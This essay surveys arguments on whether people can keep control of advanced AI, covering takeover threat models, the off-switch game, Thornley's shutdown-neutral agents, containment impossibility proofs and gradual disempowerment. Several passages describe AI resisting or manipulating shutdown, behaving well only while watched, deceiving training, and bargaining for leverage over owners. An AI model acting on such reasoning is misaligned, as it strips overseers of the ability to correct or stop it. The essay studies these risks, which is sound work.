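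Suppose the chief executive needs ten minutes of her own time to settle a question. More than eight hours pass at the company in that time, so she can settle only about one question per working day there, even if she never rests. If her staff have 100 questions a day, they must answer 99 themselves. They must also choose which one she sees and how to summarise it for her, so she loses most of her control even though nobody disobeys her.

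More general instructions would reduce the number of questions but leave more decisions to the staff. In an interview with Clearer Thinking, Aguirre imagined running a thousand times faster than his interviewer, who has asked him to invent a fusion reactor. He would want to know whether it should produce 10 gigawatts or 100, but he might wait hours or days for each reply, so he would probably make most of the decisions himself.

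A reader's comment on an article in Understanding AI, an AI newsletter, objects that the article assumes AI will never be better than generals at strategy too. The article expects people to keep the decisions that matter most. It predicts that AI will make second-by-second choices, as Waymo's driverless cars already do, but that generals will still decide which part of the battlefield to attack and what to target. Likewise, it argues, a chief executive who can settle only one question a day can choose the most important one.

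Shareholders may meet only once a year but can still replace a company's managers. To do so, they rely on auditors, courts and police who work at about the same speed as the managers. People who wanted to supervise a much faster AI in this way would need equally fast AI auditors, and would then have to trust those auditors.

The gap in speed would also be smaller in work that has to wait for physical processes. Suppose a drug project takes a human team 100 days of thinking and 20 days of laboratory tests. An AI that thinks 50 times as fast needs two days of thinking but the same 20 days of tests, so it finishes in 22 days instead of 120, about 5.5 times as fast. If a regulator adds ten days of approvals to both, the AI's project lengthens by 45% to 32 days and the human team's by only 8% to 130 days, which reduces the AI's advantage to about four times.

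*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) finds in a simulation that experiments set a minimum time for progress that no amount of intelligence removes, and that required approvals slow the most intelligent agents disproportionately. These results support mandatory checks, but such checks work only if nobody can skip them. They would also do less to slow an AI that trades shares, writes software or persuades people, because these activities need few laboratory tests.

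Aguirre claims that AGI would lead to superintelligence much faster than people commonly assume. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) notes that AI could become superhuman in narrow fields such as mathematics and hacking long before it becomes superhuman in general, which would give society more time to respond. But it also warns that a rapid explosion would leave people less time to steer away from the risks, and that threats might grow faster than defences.

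### Pressure to delegate

Aguirre thinks competition will stop companies from running their AI slowly enough for people to follow. In Keep the Future Human, he describes a chief executive whose rivals use AGI to make faster and better decisions. She starts to take her own system's advice, which is good "over and over again", and eventually her job consists of clicking "yes, go ahead". A military commander whose enemy uses AI faces the same pressure and has more to lose.

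Competition might lead firms to stop checking AI decisions, even if they would all earn more by continuing to check. In a hypothetical example with two firms, each earns 10 if people at both firms check every decision. If only one firm stops checking, it earns 14 and the other earns 5. If both stop, each earns 8. Each firm earns more by not checking, whatever the other does, so both stop and earn 8 instead of 10.

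*Who Can Say No?* (2026) concludes that control "is not taken; it is given away". It observes that each AI company can slow only its own work, and that AI agents may keep carrying out an instruction long after the person who gave it has moved on.

The firms' choice depends on how much mistakes cost them. If customers sued over bad decisions, and a firm that didn't check lost another 5 as a result, its 14 would fall to 9 and its 8 to 3. Each firm would then earn more by checking, whatever the other did. Competition therefore favours delegation mainly where unchecked decisions are profitable and the harm is small, comes later or falls on someone else.

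### The claim that the builder does not matter

If nobody could direct a superintelligence, it would matter much less who built it. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares claim that if any group builds a superintelligence with methods and understanding like today's, everyone on Earth will die.

Their argument begins with how developers make AI. Engineers adjust billions of numbers in a modern system until its outputs score well in training. They don't write its aims directly, and it may end up with aims that only loosely match the training. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which gave people a taste for sweet food because sugar provided energy. People now make sweeteners that provide almost none. Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), an interview with Soares, refers to the "alien drives" that emerge from training.

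A superintelligence with such drives would have uses for the land, energy and materials that people need to live. Its builder's intentions would matter only if training could reliably instil them, whether the builder was a company that wanted it to maximise profits or a charity that wanted it to cure diseases.

The comparison with evolution is imperfect because engineers can test a system and retrain it many times, whereas no one tested and corrected the human mind as it evolved. But tests are fallible too, as the parcel-sorting software showed. A system that predicts people will punish it for resisting may behave well until it could resist successfully.

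*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) notes that people who hold such views don't claim to know exactly how events would unfold, but they expect an uncontrolled superintelligence to eventually divert resources away from human use. Some also think it could gain great power just by sending messages that get people to do what it wants.

Others accept much of the reasoning but are far less certain. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* breaks the argument into six steps, estimates the chance of each given the ones before, and multiplies them to get about a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070. A 2022 update raised this to more than 10%. Aguirre thinks people will very probably lose control but allows that a world full of powerful, uncontrolled AI might be good for people, although it "wouldn't be our world".

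### What mathematics rules out

Some writers claim to show that control is impossible in principle. Yampolskiy's *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) presents arguments and evidence from several fields that people cannot fully control advanced AI. Haider's *The Impossibility of AI Containment* reviews five limits, which she calls incompleteness, indeterminacy, unverifiability, incomputability and incorrigibility.

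The clearest of these arguments comes from computability, the study of what computer programs can work out. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program will stop or run forever. In *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021), Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues use this result to show that no program can detect harmful AI in every case.

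The proof starts by supposing that someone has built a perfect harm-checker. For any harmless program *P*, we could write a second program that runs *P* and then, if *P* ever stops, does something harmful. The second program does harm only if *P* stops, so running the checker on it would reveal whether *P* stops. This would work for every harmless program, including ones that only do arithmetic, so the checker would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved unsolvable. A perfect checker therefore cannot exist.

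This rules out a checker that answers correctly for every possible program, but not one that sometimes answers "I don't know". A company could use such a checker safely by running only the programs the checker approves. It would reject some harmless programs, but the company needs only one good program.

The proof also does not prevent engineers from verifying a particular program that they designed to be easy to check. Anyone can see that a program that prints the numbers from 1 to 10 will stop. Engineers have verified more useful software too. In 2009 a team in Australia proved mathematically that seL4, the core of an operating system, did what its specification required.

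An advanced AI would be much harder to verify than seL4. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody chose individually, and it may change as it learns. Engineers would also have to state precisely what they want to prove. They can specify how an operating system should handle memory, but nobody has an equally precise definition of harm to people. These are serious practical difficulties, but Turing's theorem doesn't show that they can't be overcome.

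The case also depends on how strictly a writer defines control. Haider argues against "complete control", which requires full predictability and total adherence to safety requirements. A driving instructor lacks complete control in this sense because she can't predict everything her pupil will do, but she can still brake. Aguirre's five conditions don't require full predictability. He allows that people might build a controlled superintelligence by gradually expanding the abilities of formally verified systems, but says this would require a near-complete reversal of current priorities and practices.

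Another problem comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and organisms. Under Ross Ashby's *law of requisite variety*, a controller needs enough different responses to deal with the disturbances it faces. A goalkeeper who can only dive left or right will miss shots down the middle. Switching an AI off avoids this requirement because the same response works for every problem, but the AI then earns nothing. An owner who wants to profit from the AI therefore needs more precise control than someone who only wants to be safe from it.

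### From powerful AI to powerless people

AI systems could become very powerful without leaving people powerless. The philosopher Adam Bales asks what else must be true for AI's gain in power to make people lose theirs. He uses *power* to mean, roughly, whatever helps many kinds of agents pursue many kinds of aims. He mostly sets aside whether the loss would be bad, noting that a cruel dictator losing control of a society differs from a loss of democratic control.

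Some kinds of power can grow for everyone. Suppose people have 100 units of wealth and AI systems have none. If people then gain 50 and AI systems gain 900, people are 50% richer, but their share of the total has fallen from 100% to 14%. They can buy more food and medicine, but the fall in their share matters more if they have to outbid the AI systems for land or fight them.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that misaligned AGI would gain power at people's expense for two reasons. Many kinds of power, including military power, are zero-sum. People would also use whatever power they had to disable or correct a misaligned system, which gives the system a reason to take that power away. The second reason is weaker if people cannot threaten the system or do not want to. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* gives a 40% chance that power-seeking AI would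 permanently disempower nearly everyone, if all the earlier steps in its argument hold.

An AI might also hesitate to create something stronger than itself. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) considers an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and that can switch on a second AI that is better at accumulating power. In its model, the second AI would devote all its resources to gaining more power and return nothing to the first. The paperclip AI would face the same control problem with the second AI that people faced with it, so it would leave the second AI off.

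This would slow an intelligence explosion only if the AI couldn't solve the control problem that its makers had failed to solve. An AI that found a way to pass its goal on to a successor would have no reason to hold back from building one. A company could also build the stronger system itself, even if its current AI chose not to.

### Why a misaligned AI might cooperate

An AI that wanted people's resources might still do better by trading for them than by taking them. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) models a misaligned, acquisitive superintelligence that can either trade with people or steal from them. The AI cooperates when people can credibly threaten to punish theft, for example by cutting off its electricity. The paper concludes that the usual story, that a powerful and misaligned AI leads to doom, is incomplete.

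Suppose the AI gains 30 from trade. Theft brings it 100 if people can't respond and a loss of 50 if they can. If *q* is the chance that they can respond, theft brings it 100(1 − *q*) − 50*q* on average. Trade is better if *q* is above about 47%.

The answer depends heavily on how much the AI would gain by taking over. In Yudkowsky's example, the AI gained 10 from sharing its technology and 1,000 from taking over. If it again loses 50 when a takeover fails, sharing is better only if *q* is above about 94%. People who expect cooperation and people who expect a takeover could therefore agree on this logic and still disagree about how much the AI would gain or how well people could defend themselves.

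A threat to turn off an AI must also be believable. A hospital that could no longer treat patients without its AI would harm them by turning it off, and a capable AI would know this. As people hand more work to AI, the threat therefore weakens, while the AI's growing abilities make theft more tempting.

Even a cooperative AI might not be obedient. Suppose an AI makes its owner 100 a year, the best alternative system would make 60, and the AI is in a position to bargain. It could demand almost 40 worth of computing power for its own purposes, and the owner would still do slightly better by agreeing than by switching systems. The owner of the world's most capable AI would then earn barely more than a rival using the second-best.

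## The case that advanced AI can be kept under human direction

People who think advanced AI can stay under human direction rely on three separate claims. The first is that developers can train a system to want to defer to people. The second is that they can build and use AI so that no system ever needs broad autonomy. The third is that institutions can keep authority over AI as they do over powerful firms and their staff. Any one of these could be true even if the other two were false, just as a bank can protect its money either by hiring honest cashiers or by limiting the cash in each till.

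### A robot that is unsure what people want

Soares and his co-authors had looked for a scoring rule that would make an agent indifferent to its off switch. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues tried to give the agent a reason to keep the switch working. Their robot is designed to do what is best for a person, but it has incomplete information about what that is.

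The robot moves first. It can take a planned action without consulting the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

Suppose a robot's proposed action is worth +10 to the person overseeing it with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits for her decision and she always knows whether the action is good, she will allow it only when it is, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. Leaving its off switch alone is therefore worth 4 more than acting at once, because her decision is based on information the robot lacks.

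Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person always decides correctly, waiting for that decision is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out to be good or bad. Even a robot that was 99% sure of its plan would gain 0.1 by waiting.

But people make mistakes. If she decides wrongly with probability *e*, waiting is worth

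0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 10 × *e* = 6 − 10*e*.

This falls to 2 when *e* is 0.4. If she is wrong more often than that, the robot serves her better by ignoring her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a lone toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible for the car to show the child an off switch.

### When the system knows better than its overseer

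The threshold of 0.4 is also the robot's own chance of being wrong. In general, if the robot gives its action a probability *p* of being good, and the possible gain and loss are equal, waiting is better than acting only if *e* is less than 1 − *p*. The robot therefore defers only to people it expects to be wrong less often than itself. A system that was right 99% of the time would act without waiting for anyone who misjudged more than 1% of its proposals.

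An AI system has more reason to wait for human approval when a bad action would do more harm. If a bad action does 100 units of harm instead of 10, a system that is 99% sure should still wait for a person who errs up to about 9% of the time. But if the system improves until it is 99.9% sure, it should wait only if the person errs no more than about 1% of the time. The argument for deference therefore weakens as AI improves, unless its overseers improve too.

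*The Veto Variable* (2026) cites a finding by Smitha Milli and others that when people are not perfectly rational, a robot that acts on their underlying preferences can serve them better than one that follows their literal instructions. Such a robot would be aligned with its owner, but she would not control it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also mention that if the robot could learn what she wants in some other way, perhaps by reading her messages, it might disable its off switch, find out, and then decide for itself.

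The robot also has to judge its own reliability correctly, because one that is confidently wrong about what people want will see little reason to listen to them. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise finds that when the person is not fully rational, the robot will refrain from disabling its off switch only if it is uncertain about what the person wants.

Developers could make a robot doubt itself more than the evidence justifies, but this would make it less useful to its owner. An assistant that doubted everything it knew about its owner would keep asking questions or choose the wrong tasks. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, excessive doubt lowered the value the robot produced, and the loss was larger when it had more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes setting the right amount of doubt as a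 "fine balance".

The off-switch game also starts with a robot that wants what is best for the person. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that developers know how to build such a robot, and the game doesn't address that doubt.

### An agent that ignores how long it will run

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), the philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes a safeguard meant to work even if developers give an AI the wrong aims. He calls it a third line of defence, after training the AI to do what people want and training it to dislike resisting shutdown. He thinks the first two are hard because they depend on complicated human preferences. For example, an AI that avoids shutdown by manipulating its user is resisting, but one that avoids it by satisfying her is not. Thornley's safeguard relies on a simpler condition, which should be easier to instil.

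Under Thornley's condition, an agent may prefer one possible "life" to another of the same length, but it has no preference between lives of different lengths. A life ends when someone shuts the agent down. Thornley defines preference by behaviour, so an agent prefers X to Y if it always picks X, and it lacks a preference if it picks at random.

Preferences like these are *incomplete*. Thornley gives the example of someone who has no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, or between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but prefers mint with chips to plain mint. No set of scores can represent this, because pistachio would need the same score as both kinds of mint. A new contract could end the neutrality of an agent that chose by scores, but Thornley's agent stays neutral however much better the longer life becomes.

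He illustrates the result with a misaligned agent that cares only about making paperclips. Its operators want to shut it down after one step, and it can either allow this or use some of its resources to resist.

| Choice | Chance of shutdown after one step | Paperclips if it stops then | Paperclips if it runs for two steps | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 90% | 1 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Resist | 10% | 0 | 2 | 1.8 |

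An ordinary maximiser would resist shutdown, because resisting gives it an expected 1.8 paperclips and allowing shutdown gives it 1.2. Thornley's agent compares outcomes only when it runs for the same length of time in each. Allowing shutdown gives it one more paperclip whether it runs for a short or a long time, so it allows shutdown. It can predict that resisting would probably let it run for longer, but this doesn't affect its choice.

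Resisting shutdown nearly always uses up some time, energy or computing power, so Thornley concludes that such an agent would almost never resist, even though it cares only about paperclips, a goal its operators never wanted. It might still block an off switch by accident, for instance by building a factory on top of it. He suggests having several switches, since the agent is very unlikely to block them all.

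Thornley proposes training such agents by giving them less reward for repeatedly choosing lives of the same length, so that they learn to choose between lengths at random. He and his co-authors report that this works well in simple agents.

### Objections to Thornley's design

An agent that ignores its chances of survival can be reckless. Thornley gives the example of an agent that wants to increase its user's bank balance. Honest work earns $1 now and leaves a 99% chance that the agent keeps running and earns another $100. Theft earns $2 now but leaves only a 1% chance of the $100. On average, work earns $100 and theft earns $3. The agent steals anyway, because theft earns more if it is about to be shut down ($2 rather than $1) and more if it isn't ($102 rather than $101).

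Thornley replies that the owner can shut the agent down and retrain it to avoid theft, because it won't resist. But the owner would still bear the consequences of the mistakes she learned from, and she could correct only the ones she noticed.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) calls this kind of loss a "safety tax". In his example, an agent collects coins on a grid and can make the game longer by pressing a button. An agent trained with Thornley's method chooses at random between the short game and the long one, no matter how many coins the extra time would bring. A firm whose rivals used agents without this handicap would be tempted to use them too.

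Thorstad also doubts that developers need such strong measures. He compares AI to his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting it finds on a walk but drops it when told to. An AI might likewise prefer to keep running until someone asks it to stop. The request could change its preference because it cares what people want, or because it takes the request as a sign that something terrible may happen if it continues. Thorstad says that arguments that AI would resist even then depend on the further assumption that it is badly confused about human preferences or cares very little about them.

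He also objects to a mathematical argument that training does not constrain how an AI behaves in new situations. He points out that a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. This is a good reason to expect ordinary good behaviour to carry over to new situations. It is less reassuring about a system that behaves well only because it expects people to catch it if it misbehaves, since that system would have learned something different from the same training.

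*What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* raises the concern that an agent with incomplete preferences could still manipulate its shutdown button. Suppose a trading agent's operators would shut it down on 50 days out of 100, and the market is good on half of the days it would run and half of the days it would be off. The agent doesn't care how many days it runs, but it could provoke a shutdown on the 25 poor days when it would have run and prevent one on the 25 good days when it would have been off. It would still run for 50 days, all of them good, but the operators would no longer decide which days it runs.

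Thornley replied in a comment on that post that interfering with the button uses up resources, so the agent would already prefer to leave it alone. He accepts in his paper that his guarantee can fail when staying on is evidence of better prospects, as seems true of the trading agent. He expects any deliberate resistance in such cases to use few resources and be easy to notice.

An agent with incomplete preferences might also make a series of trades that leaves it with something worse than it started with. For example, it could swap mint with chips for pistachio, then pistachio for plain mint. If it noticed this danger, it might protect itself by filling in its missing preferences, and then it might care about shutdown after all. Thornley answers that the agent can instead make a plan and stick to it. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* gives a formal decision rule that lets such agents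 avoid being exploited.

A commenter on *The Shutdown Problem*, an earlier version of Thornley's proposal, doubts that training can produce these preferences and adds that the agent might build a successor that lacks them. Thornley thinks an agent that wanted help would usually copy itself, and the copies would be as neutral about shutdown as it was. To make a capable helper with different preferences, it would probably have to train one, and would then face its own alignment problem.

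### What developers ask of their models

AI companies already write down how they want their models to respond to correction. In the January 2026 version of its constitution for Claude models, Anthropic tells Claude to put human oversight ahead of its other values during the current period of AI development. Claude may object to an instruction and refuse to take part in work it finds wrong, but it may not lie to the people in charge, sabotage their work, copy itself elsewhere, or resist shutdown or retraining.

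Anthropic wants Claude to accept correction even when it is sure of its own judgement. This differs from the off-switch game, in which the robot defers because it is unsure. If the training works, Claude should keep accepting correction after it becomes better than its overseers at most decisions. But Anthropic also says it expects to give AI more autonomy as trust grows.

OpenAI's Model Spec, as of late 2025, sets a chain of command in which the company's rules come first, then instructions from businesses that build on its models, then instructions from users. It forbids the model to adopt goals of its own, including self-preservation, evading shutdown and gathering computing power.

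These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, but training may not achieve it. They also don't require models to obey their owners completely. Anthropic tells Claude to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic. A company whose model followed this rule could stop and retrain the model, but the model would refuse an order to help overthrow a government. This protection is limited because the company might also train the refusal out of the model.

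### Services instead of agents

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler argues that a system might need much less of a disposition to defer to people if it never had a long-running goal. He expects advanced AI to consist of many services, each with a limited task, a budget and an end point. Together they could do everything a superintelligent agent could, including developing new services.

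A city that wanted a bridge could ask one AI service for designs, a second to check their strength and a third to estimate the costs. Officials would then choose a design and hire a builder. If a design service has ten hours to produce a drawing, running for an eleventh would do little to further its goal. That goal is narrow, like that of parcel-sorting software built only to sort the parcel in front of it.

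Drexler also suggests asking several independently built systems for plans and having others look for flaws. Collusion would be harder if the systems had different designs and didn't remember earlier exchanges. He thinks AI research could be divided into such tasks too. An owner could then get the fast improvement that Good predicted without building an agent with plans for the world. If Drexler is right, the owner could keep control without giving up the economic lead.

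The writer Gwern Branwen had argued against an earlier form of this idea in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). He gave two reasons why users would prefer agents. First, an AI that can act for itself doesn't have to wait for a slow and expensive person to approve each step. Second, choosing its own actions makes an AI better at thinking as well as acting. It can decide which data to collect, which experiment to run and how long to spend on a hard question, so it learns more from the same resources.

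The first reason grows stronger as AI becomes more reliable. Suppose checking a decision costs a firm $2, a bad decision costs it $500, and the checker catches every mistake. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, a check saves $5 on average, more than it costs. If the error rate falls to 0.2%, a check saves only $1, so the firm does better without checking. The firm would then let through about 2,000 bad decisions in every million.

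Removing a check on an AI because its error rate is low may be sensible for a firm if the mistakes are random and each costs no more than $500. It would be a serious error if the AI behaved well while the firm was watching and saved its worst decision for later, because the check would be gone when the firm needed it.

Developers have largely gone in the direction Gwern predicted. Thornley notes that by 2025 they had demonstrated AI agents that fill in forms and order groceries on a user's computer. But an agent that orders one week's groceries has a limited task, a budget and an end point, so it also fits Drexler's description. Gwern's objection applies more strongly to work such as running a company, where somebody must keep choosing the next task. Having people choose it slows the work down, but if the AI chooses it, the collection of services starts to resemble a single agent.

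### Limits that do not need a trustworthy system

Narayanan and Kapoor think people can control AI without first aligning it or approving its every decision. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they point to methods that engineers already use for other systems, such as monitoring, access limits and automatic cut-offs. They expect controlling AI to make up a growing share of human work.

Narayanan and Kapoor stress that intelligence is different from power, and that people decide how much power an AI gets. A firm could, for example, let its AI pay invoices of up to $5,000 to suppliers on an approved list and give it no other access to the firm's money. The AI might be far better at finance than its managers and still be unable to empty the account.

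Automatic limits also reduce the problem facing Aguirre's chief executive, whose company runs 50 times faster than she does. American stock exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% from the previous day's close before mid-afternoon. People set this rule in advance, and computers apply it within moments. The chief executive could likewise set spending limits that trigger a pause, giving her time to catch up.

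Narayanan and Kapoor also expect businesses to want controllable AI, because poorly controlled systems make too many costly mistakes. The experience of two self-driving car companies supports this view. One of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian in 2018, and the company sold its self-driving unit in 2020. California suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in 2023, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in 2024.

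The main objection is that these methods work only while the AI can't get around them. A spending limit fails if the AI can break into the payment system or persuade an employee to raise the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that defenders will have AI too. The defenders' systems help if they can be trusted and are about as capable as the AI they defend against, but they don't help much against a system far ahead of every other. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect anyone to build such a system.

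### Keeping people in the decision

The journalist Timothy Lee thinks organisations will learn by trial and error where they need people. Some lawyers got into serious trouble for filing AI-written documents without checking them, and he argues that the profession now knows to check them. He expects other organisations to hand decisions to AI when the stakes are low or the AI has proved reliable, and to take some back when things go wrong. In the military, he expects generals to keep making the strategic decisions.

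Lee adds that intelligence can't replace knowledge of what people want. A chief executive who looks at an AI's blueprint for a factory may realise that she forgot to mention an important goal. So even a brilliant AI would do better to show her the plan first, for much the same reason that the robot in the off-switch game waits. The argument fails if the AI can predict what she will say, or if she approves whatever it shows her, as she might well do after a hundred excellent plans.

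Trial and error also requires mistakes that people notice and survive. A judge can spot an invented legal case and fine the lawyer, but people might not discover a well-hidden flaw in a factory's control software until it is too late. Waiting for human approval can also take too long, as it would for a bodyguard facing an attacker who is drawing a gun. Lee accepts that physical combat is one of the harder cases and expects armies to let machines make some battlefield decisions, with bad consequences.

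### Supervising AI with AI

People who supervised a much faster AI would need AI auditors they could trust. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argue in *AI Is Easy to Control* (2023) that developers can train and study AI much more thoroughly than an employer can train and study staff. Engineers can read and change every number in a neural network and put copies of it through thousands of imaginary situations. Each generation of controllable systems could then help people control the next. Belrose and Pope put the chance of an AI takeover at about 1%.

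Some researchers think human values will be among the easier things for AI to learn, since children pick up the basics within a few years. An AI could therefore learn them before it was capable of dangerous plans. Critics reply that an AI can know what people value without caring about it. Suppose one AI wants to help people and another wants something else but knows that it must seem helpful during training. If both give the same answers, they get the same reward, so the reward does not steer training towards the first.

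Belrose and Pope respond that an AI that is secretly plotting uses part of its network for the plot, and training should turn that part over to something more useful. The dispute therefore depends partly on how much of the network a hidden aim uses. Training could free up that capacity if the AI has to work out its deception again for every question, but the hidden aim may use almost none if the AI only needs a habit of doing well in tests.

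Critics also doubt that success with weaker systems will carry over to stronger ones. If each generation of AI supervises the next and has a 95% chance of keeping it under control, the chance that ten handovers in a row succeed is about 60%. This assumes that a failure is permanent. If people notice it and can go back to the previous generation, the chain is much safer.

### Whether an AI would build a stronger successor

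In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, a paperclip-making AI leaves a more powerful AI switched off because it could not control it. The paper's author, the economist Joshua Gans, imagines an economy in which the strong can take whatever they like from the weak. Anyone who switches on an AI faces a control problem if three conditions hold:

- the new AI has different aims;
- it wants more resources than its maker and everyone weaker than its maker hold;
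- it is stronger than its maker.

These conditions apply whether the maker is a person or another AI. The paperclip AI would still switch on a research AI, which would find better ways to make paperclips but have no power to seize anything. Without a helper that could seize resources, the paperclip AI would have to get them through trade, and people would be no worse off than before.

Gans considers whether the paperclip AI could order a stronger helper to gain power, hand over the resources and then stop. He doubts this would work, because the helper could never be certain that nobody would need it again, so it would keep gathering power just in case.

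Gans's result assumes that an AI can improve only by switching on separate, specialised AIs. A single AI that could make itself stronger and keep its original goal would not face this obstacle, and Gans says he can't settle whether this is possible. An AI could also get around the problem by copying itself. A thousand identical paperclip makers would share one goal, so his first condition would not hold, and together they might be strong enough to take what one could not.

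Even if Gans is right, his argument does little to reassure an owner who wants to profit from the AI. It explains why the paperclip AI might leave other people's property alone, but not why it would stop making paperclips when its owner asked for something else.

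## The case that people would keep ownership and still lose control

The off-switch game and Thornley's proposal both concern an AI that might resist its owner. People could also lose control to AI systems that never resist. Owners might hand over one decision after another because each handover makes money, and end up deciding very little even though they still hold the shares.

In *Ascended Economy?* (2016), the blogger Scott Alexander imagines this happening at a company that makes electric car batteries. At first, everyone has a purpose outside the business. The inventor hopes to help humanity, the workers support their families, the chief executive wants a yacht, the shareholders are saving for retirement, and a mother buys the car to drive her child to soccer practice. Then the company replaces the inventor with a design algorithm, the workers with robots and the chief executive with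 software. An automated fund buys the shares, and the batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials to other automated companies. Each step raises profits, but by the end the company's work has almost no connection to anything a person wants.

Alexander doubted that people would drop out completely. Somebody has to finance the first company, so people should remain the "stockholders of last resort", however many automated funds stand between them and the factory. But each layer might serve its owners slightly imperfectly. If each passed on 99% of what its owners wanted, about 37% would remain after 100 layers. He did not expect this future, because he thought superintelligence would probably arrive before anyone had automated a whole economy.

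### Why institutions have served people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people influence the economy, culture and the state in two ways. They do so deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting a company. They also do so without trying, because none of the three can run without human work and thought. The second kind of influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen it disappear.

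In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and for over a century about 60% of output has gone to pay workers. A customer can buy coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas want her money, and she has money mainly because someone wants her work. If AI did her job, she would lose her wages, and the café would then have no reason to serve her.

People might still have income from shares or the government. Kulveit and colleagues call it *relative disempowerment* when people stay prosperous but their share of spending shrinks, so more of the economy produces things for AI-run businesses. Under *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to meet basic needs because those businesses outbid them. If a family's income doubled while AI companies pushed energy prices up fivefold, the family could afford only 40% as much energy as before.

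One reason firms would replace people with AI is competition. Another is that employers pay payroll taxes and a minimum wage for a person but not for an AI. If students think AI will soon do all translation, fewer of them train as translators, which gives employers another reason to use AI.

Culture has depended on people to spread ideas, so a movement that ruined its followers usually died out with them. AI systems that write, recommend and read could keep a harmful idea going without human followers. Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a volatile personality that called itself Sydney. Users and journalists wrote about it, their writing entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of text can now bring out similar behaviour in other companies' systems.

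Governments have needed citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which has given rulers a reason to educate people and share power with them. Even a dictator needs police officers, and they might refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI companies paid most of the taxes and machines did the policing, a government would lose much less by ignoring its citizens.

People might try to use one of these systems to correct another, for example by having the government tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this would move the problem to the state, because citizens would depend on the government for income while it no longer depended on them for taxes. Companies could also use their profits to influence the government, as tobacco companies did for decades.

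### The comparison with oil states

Some governments, typically those of oil exporters, already live on money that most of their citizens do little to produce. Political scientists call these *rentier states*. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, expect advanced AI to put many more governments in that position. A state that earned its money from AI would gain little by paying for schools, because educated workers would no longer add much to its revenue.

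They suggest watching where governments get their money. Taxes on companies made up 11.5% of revenue in the average rich country in 2022, while oil provides about 30% of Norway's government revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's.

But oil states differ widely in how they treat their people. Oman and Equatorial Guinea earned about the same per person from natural resources, a little over $8,000 a year, and each was ruled for decades by one autocrat. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children fell from 159 to 9 per 1,000 births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who made the comparison, argue that autocrats with oil money build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt. Drago and Laine think AI would weaken that threat, because a government with automated surveillance and armed drones could stop most uprisings.

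Norway, whose oil fund holds more than $300,000 per citizen, did better than either. It was already a stable democracy with honest officials when it found oil. Drago and Laine cite research that countries with fairly strong democracies generally avoided the political damage that oil did elsewhere, so the comparison is less worrying for established democracies than for other countries. The claim that resource-rich countries do worse in the long run, known as the "resource curse", is also controversial, according to the economist Paul Krugman.

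AI could be more dangerous than oil. It does not run out, so a government would have less reason to develop other industries. Even oil-rich Norway needs people to run its ministries, hospitals and army, and AI might eventually do that work.

### The landowners who lost their place

Owning shares might not protect people if nobody needs their work. The AI researcher Beren Millidge, whose argument Kulveit and colleagues cite, compares such shareholders with Europe's landed aristocrats at the start of the Industrial Revolution. They owned most of the capital and dominated politics, and the new industries needed enormous investments. Yet within 100 to 200 years they had little or no importance.

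Millidge thinks they failed partly because wealth took new forms. Factories and railways grew in value much faster than farmland, and the fastest growth was often in new firms that needed little outside money. Today's index funds have a similar weakness, since they mostly hold shares in established companies.

The landowners also couldn't tell how much the newcomers would earn. Suppose a tenant farmer produces a surplus of 100 a year from a field. The landlord knows this and charges nearly all of it as rent. A manufacturer who could earn 1,000 from a factory on the same field offers 150. The landlord gladly accepts, and the manufacturer keeps 850 to invest in the next factory.

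Even small losses of this kind compound. If newcomers take 1% of the old owners' share in every round of investment, the old owners have half their original share after about 69 rounds. Millidge suspects that established owners in today's economy keep less than half of their share in each round. If they kept exactly half, they would have about 0.1% of their original share after ten rounds. Faster growth shortens each round, so the losses would come sooner. He expects people to become much richer in the meantime, even as they lose relative power.

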